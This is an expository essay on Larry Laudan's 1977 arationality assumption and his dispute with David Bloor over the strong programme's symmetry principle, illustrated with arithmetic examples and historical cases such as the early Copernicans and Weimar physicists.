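# Laudan's arationality assumption and his exchange with David Bloor

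## Which beliefs sociology was thought able to explain, before 1977

The sociology of knowledge studies how people's beliefs depend on the groups and institutions they belong to. Its practitioners have long disagreed about which beliefs it can explain, and above all about whether there is anything for a sociologist to explain when a belief is true or well reasoned. In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that sociologists should explain only the beliefs that rational merit cannot explain. He and the British sociologist David Bloor argued over the question in print in the early 1980s.

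Until the 1970s, most people who thought about the sociology of science believed, roughly, that mistaken theories called for a psychological or sociological explanation and correct ones did not. For example, suppose Anna and Ben each add 27, 48 and 36. Anna correctly writes 111, but Ben forgets to carry the 2 from the units column and writes 91. To explain Ben's answer, most of us would look for something that went wrong, such as tiredness, pressure from his employer to hurry, or a school that never drilled him in carrying. To explain Anna's, we would naturally say that the figures come to 111, and that seems to be enough. Someone who thinks the two answers need different kinds of explanation will leave Anna's to arithmetic and hand only Ben's to a psychologist or sociologist.

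### Mannheim's exemption

Kettler and Meja, in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, trace the name "sociology of knowledge" to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who coined it in 1924, and to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who adopted it a year later for a rival approach. Scheler wanted the field to explain when and in what circumstances a piece of knowledge emerged and won acceptance. According to *Sociology of knowledge* (2012), Mannheim was mainly interested in ideology and its part in how people think their society works. For example, a landowner and a farm labourer may hold different views of what rent is for, plausibly in part because of their social positions.

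Mannheim did not extend this treatment to all knowledge. He wrote that social determination is a demonstrated fact wherever we can show that thinking has not developed by "immanent laws", and has not followed only from the nature of things or from logical possibilities. Bloor later quoted this test in an essay for *Scientific Knowledge Socialized*, edited by Hronszky, Feher and Dajka (1988). A subject was therefore exempt if each step in it followed from the step before or from the objects under study. Mathematics and natural science seemed to be such subjects, since the total of 27, 48 and 36, for example, does not vary with the class or nationality of the person adding.

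Bloor often wrote that Mannheim had "stopped short" at natural science because he lacked nerve. *A Mannheim for All Seasons* (2008) argues that this charge contradicts Mannheim's own work, which was a response to modernity and approaching fascism. It also argues that Bloor knew Mannheim chiefly through a series of essays by the American sociologist Robert Merton. If that is correct, the exemption for natural science in Bloor's account is probably sharper than any Mannheim wanted to defend. Someone trying to understand political ideology in those years could have left physics aside for reasons other than timidity.

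The exemption was older than Mannheim. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim explained even the categories of number, space, time and class in traditional societies by social structure (clan divisions, hierarchies, and the seasons of hunting and farming), but he declined to do the same for modern science. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in her paper for Hronszky and colleagues, gives two reasons. His theory rested on an evolutionary view of history that itself came from science, so a social explanation of science seemed to undermine the theory's own basis. He also took scientific method to be the highest form that knowledge had reached, which put it, for the time being, beyond criticism.

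### Merton and Lakatos

Merton studied science as an institution. In 1942 he proposed that four norms, listed in Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, operate in the scientific community. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim without regard to who makes it, and communism means that findings belong to everyone. Disinterestedness means that the work serves knowledge, not private advantage, and organised scepticism means that colleagues check a claim before they accept it. Iseda doubts that scientists live by these norms, and points out that those who break them do not seem to suffer for it.

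That objection applies to Merton's picture of scientists, not to his choice of subject, which matters more here. The norms might explain why a community that followed them would be good at catching mistakes, but they cannot explain why its members believe that heat is a form of motion and not a fluid. For an explanation of that belief, a follower of Merton would refer us to the physicists and their experiments.

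Social causes (a group's interests, institutions, training or conventions) were used to explain a belief only when it was false or irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* attributes this policy to both Merton's kind of sociology and the philosophers of the time, and calls it an "inertial principle", Steve Fuller's term. Just as a moving body keeps to a straight line unless a force acts on it, a thinker is assumed to reason rationally unless some interest or prejudice interferes, so only departures from rationality need such a cause. In practice, this produces a sociology of error, which gives social causes only for beliefs that somebody has already judged false or irrational.

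Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science, turned the policy into an explicit procedure for historians in 1971. The historian first picks a methodology, a set of rules that defines rational conduct in science, and then identifies in the record everything scientists did that accords with the rules. This is the internal history of science, and the rules explain it. Psychological and social causes explain only the rest, which is external history.

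Lakatos proposed his own version of the rules. He held that scientists work in research programmes, long series of theories built around a fixed core of ideas, and that a programme does well as long as it keeps predicting unexpected facts. He also thought that the best methodology is the one by which the largest part of the history of science counts as rational. Sociologists would therefore explain only what falls outside the philosopher's definition of rationality, and they would have less to explain as that definition improved.

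The weakness of this division between philosophy and sociology is that it shifts when the definition of rationality changes. Bloor's example, from the same 1988 essay, is the chemist Joseph Priestley, who went on defending phlogiston, the substance once supposed to escape from burning bodies, long after most chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. By 1796 he was nearly alone. On Lakatos's original idea, Bloor argues, Priestley was irrational because he clung to a programme that a rival had overtaken, so his stubbornness belongs to external history. But critics asked Lakatos exactly when a scientist must give up a failing programme, and he had no answer. He came to allow that a scientist may rationally stay with one provided he is honest about its problems. Under this changed definition, Lakatos's follower Alan Musgrave could report that Priestley had been perfectly rational all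 along, which moved his case from the sociologist to the philosopher.

By then the division had already begun to weaken. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn had stressed how much ordinary research depends on scientists' training and the distinctive culture of each specialist community. These social factors operate inside science even when it is going well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the erosion of the internal and external distinction from Kuhn.

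### Bloor's four tenets

The people who gave up the division altogether worked at the Science Studies Unit in Edinburgh, which the university had set up to teach scientists about science and society. Bloor described its early days to François Briatte in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007). Bloor was the philosopher of the group, Barry Barnes the sociologist and Steven Shapin the historian. All three were in their twenties and had scientific backgrounds (Bloor had moved from mathematics and philosophy to experimental psychology), and they were used to asking for causes. Bloor called what came out of their conversations the strong programme. He set it out in the first chapter of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) as four requirements on any sociological explanation of knowledge.

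1. Causality: the explanation must give the conditions that bring a belief about.
2. Impartiality: it must cover true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, successes and failures. Both sides of each division need explaining.
3. Symmetry: the same types of cause must explain the beliefs on both sides.
4. Reflexivity: the same kind of explanation must apply to sociology itself.

Durkheim had stopped at reflexivity, the requirement that sociology's explanations apply to sociology itself. Sociologists can accept this requirement only if a belief isn't discredited by having a social cause, because otherwise they would undermine their own work each time they explained it. Under a sociology of error, a social cause always counts against a belief, since sociologists look for one only after the belief has failed. Bloor had to break this association between social causes and error before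 the rest of his programme could make sense.

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse, but the sums illustrate the difference. Suppose a schoolteacher explains Ben's 91 by his haste and says only that Anna's 111 needs no explanation. She breaks the rule of impartiality because she has explained only one of the two answers. If she then adds that Anna wrote 111 because she grasped what the figures required, she has explained both answers and is impartial. She still isn't symmetrical, because she uses one type of cause, insight into arithmetic, to explain the right answer and another, haste, to explain the wrong one.

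To satisfy symmetry, she would have to ask the same questions about both pupils, such as how each learned to add, whether they were in a hurry, and whether anyone checked. She might find that Anna's school made her write the carried figure at the top of the next column, while Ben's let him keep it in his head. Training would then explain both answers, even though the two pupils were trained differently. Symmetry allows this because Bloor asks for the same kinds of cause, and Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, collects later passages in which Bloor says he does not mean identical causes. An identical cause could hardly explain why one answer was 111 and the other 91.

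Whether an explanation is symmetrical depends on how finely causes are sorted into "types". If the types are broad enough, "something happened in the brain" covers every belief. If they are narrow enough, carrying the 2 is a different type of cause from forgetting to carry it, and no explanation could be symmetrical. Bloor used his opponents' sorting, which separated reasons from social or psychological causes. On Shahryari's reading, he objected that they used one type to explain the beliefs they approved of and the other to explain the rest, but with a few late exceptions he did not object to the distinction itself.

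The symmetry principle also does not claim that all causes are social. Bloor writes in the first tenet, "Naturally there will be other types of causes apart from social ones". Anna and Ben both need eyesight and memory to do their sums, though Anna gets hers right and Ben gets his wrong. Bloor does hold that social causes are always among the causes of scientific knowledge. In his encyclopedia entry *Sociology of knowledge* (1998), he says that our natural capacity for reasoning and our sense experience are necessary for scientific knowledge but not sufficient, and that conventions and institutions contribute to its content and style. Even in addition, writing numbers in tens, lining them up in columns and carrying are conventions that Anna learned from other people. This is a modest claim about addition, but Bloor meant it to hold for physics and for mathematics well beyond sums too. Three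 of the eight chapters in the contents list of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (second edition, 1991) are on mathematics and logic.

Critics have often taken Bloor to be making a much more extreme claim, that evidence and the material world play no part in what scientists conclude. Bloor told Briatte that this is a "completely indefensible reading" of the strong programme, and that it might at most fit isolated remarks by Harry Collins, a sociologist of the separate school at Bath. Iseda quotes one such remark, that sociologists must treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it", an instruction that does not appear in Bloor's tenets.

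They also do not imply that all beliefs are equally good. In the same interview, Bloor said that symmetry requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that it presupposes a difference between the two, since otherwise there would be nothing to be symmetrical about. Hesse makes a related point with the example of an anthropologist among the physicists of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. He would have to learn their standards of testing and argument to understand them, and he could report that these differ from the standards of other cultures. He would then ask how the physicists came to have them, a question the older sociology did not address.

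### Rational belief as its own explanation

Bloor charged that his predecessors sorted beliefs into right and wrong and gave psychological or social causes only for the wrong ones. For the right ones, he wrote, "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation". He called this view the autonomy of knowledge, and sometimes the teleological view. In later work he placed Mannheim, Merton, Lakatos and Laudan in the same tradition.

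He objects that it gets the order of enquiry wrong. If an investigator grades beliefs first and then picks the type of cause to match, the causes he finds will reproduce his grading, whatever was actually at work. The grades can also change. Suppose the last figure in Anna and Ben's column turns out to be 16, and a smudge had made the 1 look like a 3. The true total is then 91, so Ben is right and Anna is wrong, although nothing about how either of them reached their answer has changed. Anyone who said that Anna wrote 111 because it was the correct answer must now withdraw that explanation, and it is hard to see how it could ever have explained her answer.

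This seems to me to rule out truth as a cause of belief, but it is a weaker objection to explaining Anna's answer by how well she reasoned.

She correctly added the figures she could see, so her answer was as reasonable after the discovery as before it. Ben is right by luck. Bloor can reply that philosophers also revise their verdicts on reasoning, as they did with Priestley. Still, the smudge example shows that the truth of a belief is separate from the rationality of holding it. Bloor lists the two together in his complaint, but Laudan based his 1977 rule on rationality alone.

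## Laudan's rule of 1977 and the argument for it

Laudan stated his rule on page 202 of *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) and called it the arationality assumption. It allows sociologists to "step in to explain beliefs if and only if those beliefs cannot be explained" by their rational merits (quoted in Freedman 2005, *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*).

Because the rule says "if and only if", it bars sociologists from explaining a belief when its rational merits explain why someone holds it, and lets them look for a social cause when those merits don't. So a sociologist may study Ben's 91 but not Anna's 111. Other disciplines may study Ben's answer too. His trouble was haste, which a psychologist might explain better than a sociologist would. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics given at a 1978 conference, Laudan (1981) wrote that when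 a rational explanation fails, historians should turn to other kinds, often psychological or socio-economic.

The philosopher Newton-Smith (1981), in *The Rationalist Programme and the Explanation of Scientific Change*, sums up the resulting division of labour as "sociology is only for deviants". This isn't quite right, as his own quotations from Laudan show. Laudan leaves it to sociologists to explain why a scientist accepts a theory when a rival is better, works on a theory that is getting nowhere, or gives a problem more or less weight than it deserves. But he also leaves it to them to explain why a scientist chooses one of two equally good theories. A chemist making that choice isn't being irrational, whichever theory he picks, but its merits can't explain why he didn't pick the other. Perhaps he picked it because his teacher had worked on it.

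### What counts as a rational merit

To apply the rule, we need a way to judge a belief's rational merits. In the prologue to his book, which appeared in French as *La dynamique de la science*, Laudan defines a rational choice as the choice of the theory that makes the most progress, and he measures progress by the problems that theories solve. Philosophers had usually started from rationality, saying that science makes progress when scientists keep choosing the more rational theory. Laudan starts from progress because he thinks we have a clearer idea of it than of rationality.

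A typical problem is why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Laudan says that a theory solves a problem if the theory, together with the initial conditions, entails a description of the puzzling state of affairs. The theory doesn't have to be true, or even probable. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is false, but it solved the problem of Mars because it entailed the planet's apparent backward motion.

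Laudan's rule for comparing rival theories is to "prefer theories which solve the larger number of problems". Popper and Lakatos had wanted to compare theories by their content, meaning everything that follows from them, but every theory has infinitely many consequences, so one theory can rarely be shown to have more than another. Laudan counts only the consequences that somebody has already observed to hold, which are finite in number.

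The philosopher Noretta Koertge objected to this in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*. She argued that if entailment is enough for a solution, every crank is successful, since a crank can always devise a theory that entails the facts he cares about. Laudan answered that he uses solutions to appraise whole theories against their rivals, and doesn't treat each solution as equally plausible. This seems a fair but limited reply, since a crank who explains one fact would still rank far below a physicist who explains fifty.

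Theories also face what Laudan calls conceptual problems, which arise when a theory conflicts with other well-founded views. For example, Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves conflicted with Aristotle's mechanics, the accepted physics of the time. Laudan thinks scientists are right to take such conflicts seriously. He even allows theology and social and political philosophy to count for or against a scientific theory, provided they are empirically well founded, and he believes that each of them has been at some time. He therefore counts a much wider range of considerations as rational merits than most philosophers would have, which leaves fewer beliefs for sociologists to explain.

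Counting solved problems is hard because some problems matter more than others. Suppose theory A solves six problems and theory B solves five, including one that A can't solve. If all problems count equally, A wins six to five. If that one problem counts three times as much as each of the others, B wins seven to six. Laudan admitted in his reply that he still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them, and he described his model as a sketch.

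This gap matters for the arationality assumption because we need the weights to decide whether B was the rational choice, and so whether a sociologist may explain why anyone chose it. Yet Laudan says that the weighting of problems is probably the part of science most open to pressure from class, nationality and finance, and he invites sociologists to study it. He can keep judgments of rationality separate from the sociology of weighting only if each problem deserves a particular weight, whatever weight a community gives it. Without a way to find the deserved weights, the boundary between philosophy and sociology is undefined in every case where the weights determine which choice was rational.

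### Why truth drops out

Laudan leaves truth out of his account of rationality because he thinks including it would make science irrational. He argues that it isn't rational to adopt a goal if we don't know how to reach it, couldn't recognise when we had reached it, and can't tell whether we are getting closer. He thinks true scientific theories are such a goal. But scientists can tell whether a theory entails what they have observed.

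So whether a belief is rational depends on when someone holds it. New observations add problems, new rivals change the comparison, and methods of testing improve. Laudan's example is Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift. Laudan says it was irrational to accept this theory in the 1930s, although it is rational to accept a rather similar one now. Likewise, discovering the smudge in Anna's column didn't make her answer any less reasonable.

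Laudan says that in any period some methods are better supported than others, and that scientists should judge by the best ones available, not by whatever standards they like. Westman (1981), in *Towards a Richer Model of Man*, points out that Laudan also applies one standard to everyone in every period, which is how successful a line of research is overall at solving problems, compared with its rivals.

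### The procedure, applied to the early Copernicans

A historian who follows Laudan first reconstructs the options and standards of the time. She then judges whether the choice was rational by those standards and looks for a sociological explanation only if it wasn't. Westman, a historian of astronomy, tried this method on the scholars who had to decide what to think of Copernicus's theory after its publication in 1543.

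By the 1590s an astronomer had three main options: Ptolemy's system, Copernicus's, and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth. Astronomers judged these systems partly by whether they agreed with the observed positions of the planets and with Aristotle's mechanics. Copernicus's theory did well on several old problems, explaining why planets seem to move backwards, why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun, and in what order the planets lie. But it required a moving Earth, which Copernicus himself admitted would seem absurd.

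The historian's verdict depends on Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. It is rational to accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far, but it can also be rational to pursue a newer one that is solving problems faster. So sixteenth-century astronomers could rationally pursue the Copernican theory but not accept it. Westman counted ten people who did accept it before 1600, among them Kepler, Galileo and Giordano Bruno. On this verdict all ten were irrational, and Tycho and the Jesuits who came to accept his system were the most rational. Westman thought this result implausible, but Laudan accepted it. He replied that the fact that a theory later turned out to be better is no reason to think it was rational to accept it from the start. Laudan seems to be right about this, and anyone who judges beliefs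 by what was rational at the time has to accept some such verdicts.

Sociologists or psychologists may now explain the ten. Westman had already proposed an explanation for one of them, Rheticus, who was Copernicus's first disciple. Rheticus's father was beheaded for sorcery when Rheticus was fourteen. Westman suggested that Rheticus found a replacement father in Copernicus and therefore valued his solutions more highly than other astronomers did. Laudan allowed that this might be correct. He distinguished cognitive goals, such as understanding and reliable knowledge, from non-cognitive ones, such as a large salary or the respect of one's peers. Someone who accepts a theory because he wants a replacement father is pursuing a non-cognitive goal, so his acceptance is cognitively irrational and Laudan has no objection to a psychological explanation of it.

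The rule works less well for the many astronomers who did not accept Copernicus. Their rejection was rational, so the rule bars the sociologist from explaining it. But Westman has a social explanation of it too. University astronomers taught elementary mathematics and made almanacs. Questions about the physical nature of the heavens belonged to the professors of philosophy, who had higher status and better pay, and an astronomer who raised them was intruding on their subject. Attitudes changed as astronomers moved to royal courts, where these restrictions didn't apply.

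Westman uses the division of labour in universities to explain both why most astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth moves and why they neglected Copernicus's most promising ideas. Under Laudan's rule, a sociologist may use it to explain only the neglect, and only if the neglect was irrational. She must ignore it when she explains the rejection, even though the same men, in the same jobs, were responsible for both. It is hard to believe that the division of labour affected what astronomers worked on but not what they believed.

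### Laudan's grounds for stopping at reasons

Laudan could answer that he never denied the effect. His rule sets the point at which historians should stop looking for causes, even if further causes exist. The book supports this reading. Westman cites a passage where Laudan acknowledges that rational and social factors continually mix (page 209), and another where he takes from John Stuart Mill the point that nobody can list every antecedent of an event (page 210). An explanation therefore has to pick out the circumstances that seem most crucial. Laudan concludes that when a thinker does what is rational, we need "inquire no further into the causes of his action".

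Laudan offers the rule as a method, but he can't keep it entirely free of claims about causes. Saying that a belief's merits explain why a person held it is already a claim about how he came to hold it. Laudan also described his book as an account of the factors that have in fact influenced scientists' decisions. If those factors turned out to be mostly social even in the rational cases, the rule would be a bad method, because historians who followed it would ignore them.

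Mill's point is correct, but it doesn't support Laudan's rule in particular. An insurance inspector who blames a fire on a short circuit rightly leaves out the oxygen in the room, since everyone knows it was there. This shows that every explanation leaves something out, but not that explanations of rational beliefs should always leave out the social causes. In the case of the astronomers, most readers wouldn't know about the division between mathematics and philosophy, and they would learn more from it than from another list of the merits of Aristotle's mechanics.

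Newton-Smith also gives an argument from ordinary life on behalf of Laudan's side. When we learn that a friend had good reasons for what he did, we usually let the matter rest, and we think of psychologists only when his behaviour makes no sense. This is true, but probably because we are more curious about what we don't expect. We can lose interest in Anna's answer of 111 while there is still plenty to find out about how she learned to add.

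Laudan's remaining argument, the most substantial of the three, is about results. Westman reports that on pages 218 and 219 Laudan says sociologists have done very badly at explaining scientific beliefs. Laudan argues that their concepts, such as social class, economic background and occupational role, are too crude, and that the great majority of scientific beliefs seem to have "no social significance whatever". If this is right, a historian who has a good rational explanation would be wasting her time looking for a social one.

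A poor record is a reason for historians to expect little from sociology for now, but it can't justify a permanent rule. The field was young in 1977, and it could hardly improve its record on rational beliefs if its members followed Laudan's rule and didn't study such beliefs. The historian Steven Shapin later began *History of Science and its Sociological Reconstructions* by remarking that one can debate whether a historical sociology of scientific knowledge is possible "or one can do it". Laudan wanted to judge sociology by its results, which requires somebody to do the research.

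Under Laudan's rule, sociologists can still study some questions about rational beliefs. They can study how laboratories and scientific societies work, since that doesn't involve explaining why anyone holds a belief. Newton-Smith adds that philosophers on Laudan's side generally allow social factors to help explain how fast a new theory spreads. So a sociologist may explain why a good theory took thirty years to reach the universities, but not why the professors there came to believe it.

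### Weimar physicists, phrenologists and physicians

Three detailed case studies were already in print when Laudan's book came out. The best known is Paul Forman's 1971 study of German physicists after the First World War. Forman argued that defeat had turned the educated public against science, and especially against the idea that everything happens by strict causal law. Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, which treated causality as the lifeless thinking of a civilisation in decline, sold in huge numbers. Physicists depended on this public for their standing. From about 1919, several of them renounced strict causality in lectures and essays. Quantum mechanics, which gave physicists strong grounds to doubt it, was not developed until 1925 and 1926.

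A physicist who renounced causality in 1921 could instead have kept looking for causal laws of the atom. The existing quantum theory couldn't account for the spectrum of helium or for how some spectral lines split in a magnetic field. These failures were good evidence that physicists needed a new theory, but much weaker evidence that the new theory would do without causes. The physicist might reasonably have explored that idea, but he had no good grounds to accept it. Laudan's rule therefore allows a sociological explanation of his decision, such as Forman's.

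A physicist who gave up causality in 1928 had strong rational grounds for doing so. By then Max Born had interpreted quantum mechanics as giving only the probabilities of events, and Werner Heisenberg had published his uncertainty principle. Under Laudan's rule, the sociologist must therefore not try to explain the physicist's belief. Up to this point the rule gives sensible results, and it draws attention to the dates, which Forman's case depends on.

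But suppose the two are the same man, who gave up causality in 1921 to please his audience and is still giving the same lecture in 1928. If we follow the procedure, we have to drop the social explanation of his belief around 1927, even though his reasons for holding it may not have changed. Laudan might reply that the man has surely read Heisenberg by 1928. Perhaps he has, but we would still need to know whether it made any difference to him, for example whether he would have gone back to causality if the new theory had restored it. We can't learn that by judging that his belief was rational in 1928.

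The wide class of conceptual problems creates another difficulty. Spengler's philosophy of history was hardly well founded in experience, so its conflict with physics wouldn't count as a rational consideration. But David Hume had raised doubts about causality in the eighteenth century, and the physicist Ernst Mach had revived them. If the lecturer of 1921 cited Mach, one historian could read his lecture as a response to a genuine conceptual problem, and another as an attempt to win over a hostile audience.

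Shapin's 1975 study is about phrenology in Edinburgh in the 1820s. Phrenology was the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. Shapin connected support for it with groups outside the city's elite, and opposition to it with the university and the established professions, so he explained both sides by their social position. A historian following Laudan would have to ask which side had the better arguments at the time. If the anatomists who opposed phrenology did, she could keep Shapin's account of its supporters but would have to drop his account of its opponents, although he had found the same kind of evidence about both. Cantor (1975), in *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, accepted much of Shapin's history but denied that Shapin had explained the debate in social terms. A historian can challenge Shapin's evidence and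 assumptions in this way without first deciding who was rational.

Theodore Brown's 1970 study concerns the London College of Physicians, whose fellows included Walter Charleton. In the late seventeenth century the College adopted the view that the body is a kind of machine. Brown argued that the College was losing authority to rival practitioners and wanted to share in the prestige of the new science. Under Laudan's rule, this counts as an explanation only if the mechanical view solved no more problems than the older medicine did. Yet physicians could have had both good reasons for the new view and a professional interest in it, and a historian who found strong evidence of both would have to leave one out.

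### Objections

The weakness in the Forman case is general, and Newton-Smith states it most clearly. Showing that past scientists made what we regard as the right choice does not explain why they made it. To explain that, we need to know their own goals and beliefs. Otherwise, rationality would be "a sort of invisible hand" guiding scientists to the right theory without their noticing.

Newton-Smith aims this criticism mainly at Lakatos, who divided the history of science by the philosopher's own rules. It applies less to Laudan, because he judges past scientists by the standards of their time. In his reply to critics, Laudan also says that being rational means at least doing what one believes will serve one's goals. But in the book he says that a thinker's irrational conduct needs a further explanation "even if he believes it to be rational". There, the need for further explanation depends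 on whether the conduct was in fact rational, whatever the thinker believed.

Westman gives an example of the trouble this causes. Andreas Osiander, who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, maintained that astronomers can't know the physical causes of what they observe. This was a respectable philosophical position, and Laudan would probably have judged it rational. But it also served Osiander's aim of protecting Copernicus from the charge of trespassing on philosophy. An investigator who stopped after judging the position rational would never learn this.

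The objection succeeds against the rule of 1977. Laudan needs to add that the good reasons were the believer's own and that they led him to the belief. He moved towards this in 1981 with a new definition of rational belief. The amended rule would be more plausible but harder to apply, because the historian could no longer tell from the evidence alone which beliefs need no sociological explanation. She would first have to investigate the causes of each belief.

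Newton-Smith still keeps part of Laudan's division. He imagines a slave owner who believes that black people are less intelligent than white people, on evidence far weaker than he would require for a similar claim about two breeds of horse. The man's stated reasons don't explain his belief, but his interest in cheap labour may. If those reasons had met the man's usual standard of evidence, Newton-Smith would accept them as the explanation. We can tell these two ways of coming to a belief apart without using our own views on what was rational to believe.

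Barry Barnes, who reviewed *Progress and Its Problems* in 1979, rejected divisions of this kind altogether. *Emergence of a Radical Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* (1993) traces his position to his earliest work, in which he criticised anthropologists for explaining different belief systems in different ways. In a passage that Newton-Smith quotes, Barnes accepts that we will go on judging some beliefs better than others, but says we must recognise these judgements "as having no relevance to the task of sociological explanation".

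Newton-Smith replies that a sociologist can't even identify what people believe unless she assumes that many of their beliefs are true or reasonable. This is plausible, because if a stranger points at the rain and says something, we usually work out what he means by assuming that he has noticed the rain. But Barnes can accept this, because using such judgements to find out what somebody believes is different from using them to choose which type of cause explains the belief. So Barnes has a workable alternative to Laudan's procedure, but he hasn't refuted Laudan. Both are recommending a method, and we would have to see which one produces better explanations.

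The philosopher Richard Jennings (1984) argued in *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* that we should reject the rule because Laudan's arguments for it are unsound, it has absurd consequences, and it makes it harder for philosophers and sociologists to work together. He is right that the arguments from Mill and from everyday life are unsound, for the reasons above, while the argument from sociology's poor record supports at most a temporary preference for rational explanations.

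The rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose a sociologist thinks Ben got his sum wrong because his school never made him write down the figure he carried. Ben's answer was a mistake, so Laudan allows her to investigate. The obvious test is to compare Ben with pupils like Anna, whose schools did insist on it. If Anna and her classmates get such sums right far more often, and nothing else separates the two groups, the sociologist has good evidence that training made the difference. But then it made the difference for Anna as well as for Ben, and the rule forbids the sociologist to say so about Anna. Letting her use Anna only as a comparison wouldn't help much, because finding that training separates the two pupils already explains part of both answers.

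The example also supports Jennings's complaint about cooperation. Under Laudan's rule, the sociologist has to wait for a philosopher to tell her which pupils reasoned well, and may then report on only some of them. This counts against the rule because Laudan was recommending a way to divide up research, and his division would stop sociologists from properly testing even the explanations he permits. It would not count against a claim about causes, since such a claim can be inconvenient and still be true.

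## Laudan's attack on the symmetry principle in 1981

In 1977 Laudan had set out which beliefs sociologists should not try to explain. Four years later he argued directly against Bloor in *The Pseudo-Science of Science?*, published in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*. Marxists, followers of the French historian Michel Foucault and others had recently begun to give social explanations of true scientific beliefs as well as false ones. Laudan chose Bloor's strong programme because it was the most influential of these efforts and went furthest. Benda (2014), in *Racionální a sociální*, a Czech dissertation on the dispute, identifies three complaints in the paper: that Bloor misrepresented philosophers, that he had no right to call his programme scientific, and that the symmetry principle was wrong.

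According to Laudan, Bloor had accused some philosophers of thinking that rational beliefs have no causes. Laudan replied that no philosopher thinks this. He argued that a good reason can cause a belief just as an employer's pressure can. Bloor could call such a belief uncaused, in Laudan's view, only if he assumed that all causes of belief are social.

This reply narrows the dispute to which types of cause explain which beliefs. Once reasons count as causes, Laudan can agree with Bloor that every belief has a cause. His position is then impartial but not symmetrical, like that of the schoolteacher who attributed Ben's 91 to haste and Anna's 111 to insight.

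### Whether the strong programme is scientific

Bloor claimed that his programme's four tenets (causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity) made it the scientific way to study science. Laudan answered that we can't tell whether the tenets make a field scientific unless we know what separates science from everything else. Philosophers call this the demarcation problem, and Laudan thought they had failed to solve it. He checked whether any of the tenets distinguishes the recognised sciences from other subjects.

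Laudan denied that looking for the causes of beliefs makes sociology a science, though he had no objection to looking for them. Classical kinematics describes how bodies move but not what makes them move, and Laudan said that statistical and quantum mechanics also do without causal processes. Theologians and metaphysicians, on the other hand, discuss causes all the time.

Laudan thought impartiality and reflexivity were so uncontroversial that Bloor hardly needed to state them. If every belief has a cause, then true beliefs, false beliefs and the beliefs of sociologists all have causes. But people outside science can accept this too.

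Laudan objected only to symmetry, which he thought goes against what scientists do. When two things seem to work differently, scientists are willing to use different models for them. A doctor who finds that one patient's cough comes from an infection and another's from an allergy doesn't insist on the same type of cause for both. Laudan concluded that philosophers who explain rational and irrational beliefs differently are closer to scientific practice than Bloor is.

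This is a good point against anyone who insists on one type of cause whatever the evidence. But the doctor examined both patients before she decided that their coughs had different causes. Laudan's 1977 rule uses a belief's merits to decide which type of cause it has, before anyone has examined how the believer came to hold it. So the comparison with scientists counts against his own rule at least as much as against Bloor.

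Laudan expanded on his doubts about demarcation in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* calls the result a "much noted death certificate", but adds that philosophers have since revived the problem. Some try to clarify what science is without giving necessary and sufficient conditions, while Hansson thinks a definition is possible if each discipline adds its own criteria. The case against Bloor doesn't depend much on who is right, because a sociologist could give up the word "scientific" and still ask whether the same types of cause explain rational and irrational beliefs. Without a way to say what makes a subject scientific, critics also can't show that the strong programme is a pseudo-science, which may be why Laudan's 1981 title ends in a question mark.

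### Three kinds of symmetry

Bloor's third tenet, as Iseda quotes it, is that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". The word "say" suggests that truth and falsity are only one example, and the tenet of impartiality lists two other pairs. Laudan therefore divided the principle into separate claims, which *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case* (Feher 1996) quotes from his paper. Epistemic symmetry is the claim that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Rational symmetry is the same claim about rational and irrational beliefs, and pragmatic symmetry about successful and unsuccessful ones.

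Laudan accepted epistemic symmetry. Following David Hume and Karl Popper, he held that we can never be certain that a general statement is true, so its truth cannot help explain why anyone believes it. He thought that truth would matter to the explanation if we could be certain of it. His argument is weaker than it needed to be, since the smudge in Anna and Ben's column showed that truth explains a belief poorly even when nobody doubts that the belief is true.

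Laudan rejected pragmatic symmetry, arguing that scientists hold many beliefs because those beliefs have worked in practice. Whether he is right depends on when the success came. Suppose a farmer believes that early sowing is best because her last six early crops did well. Those crops help explain her belief, but the seventh can't, because it hasn't grown yet. Success can explain a belief in this way only if the believer already knows about it, in which case it is one of their reasons for the belief. The dispute about successful beliefs is therefore mostly part of the dispute about rational ones.

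### The argument from prior reasons

Laudan admitted that philosophers have no universally valid definition of rationality, but he argued that he could refute rational symmetry with just one definition on which a belief's rationality makes a difference to how the belief came about. He chose one he considered familiar. In the sentence Feher quotes, a belief is rational if the believer can give reasons for holding it and show that he had them before he adopted it.

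1. A belief is rational if the believer had reasons for it before he adopted it, and adopted it because of them. Otherwise it is irrational.
2. People reach some beliefs by reasoning in this way. They reach others without reasoning, for example when social or psychological forces act on them directly.
3. So different mechanisms produce rational and irrational beliefs.
4. An explanation of a belief should cite the mechanism that produced it.
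5. Reasoning and the direct action of social or psychological forces are different types of cause.
6. So different types of cause explain rational and irrational beliefs, and rational symmetry is false.

The definition in the first step differs from Laudan's 1977 definition, under which a rational choice meant choosing the theory that had made the most progress. Laudan had accepted that all ten early Copernicans were irrational, because Copernicus's theory was not yet the most successful one. But Kepler, one of the ten, had plenty of arguments for a moving Earth. If those arguments convinced him, his belief was rational under the new definition, and a historian no longer needs to explain it by a replacement father or anything similar.

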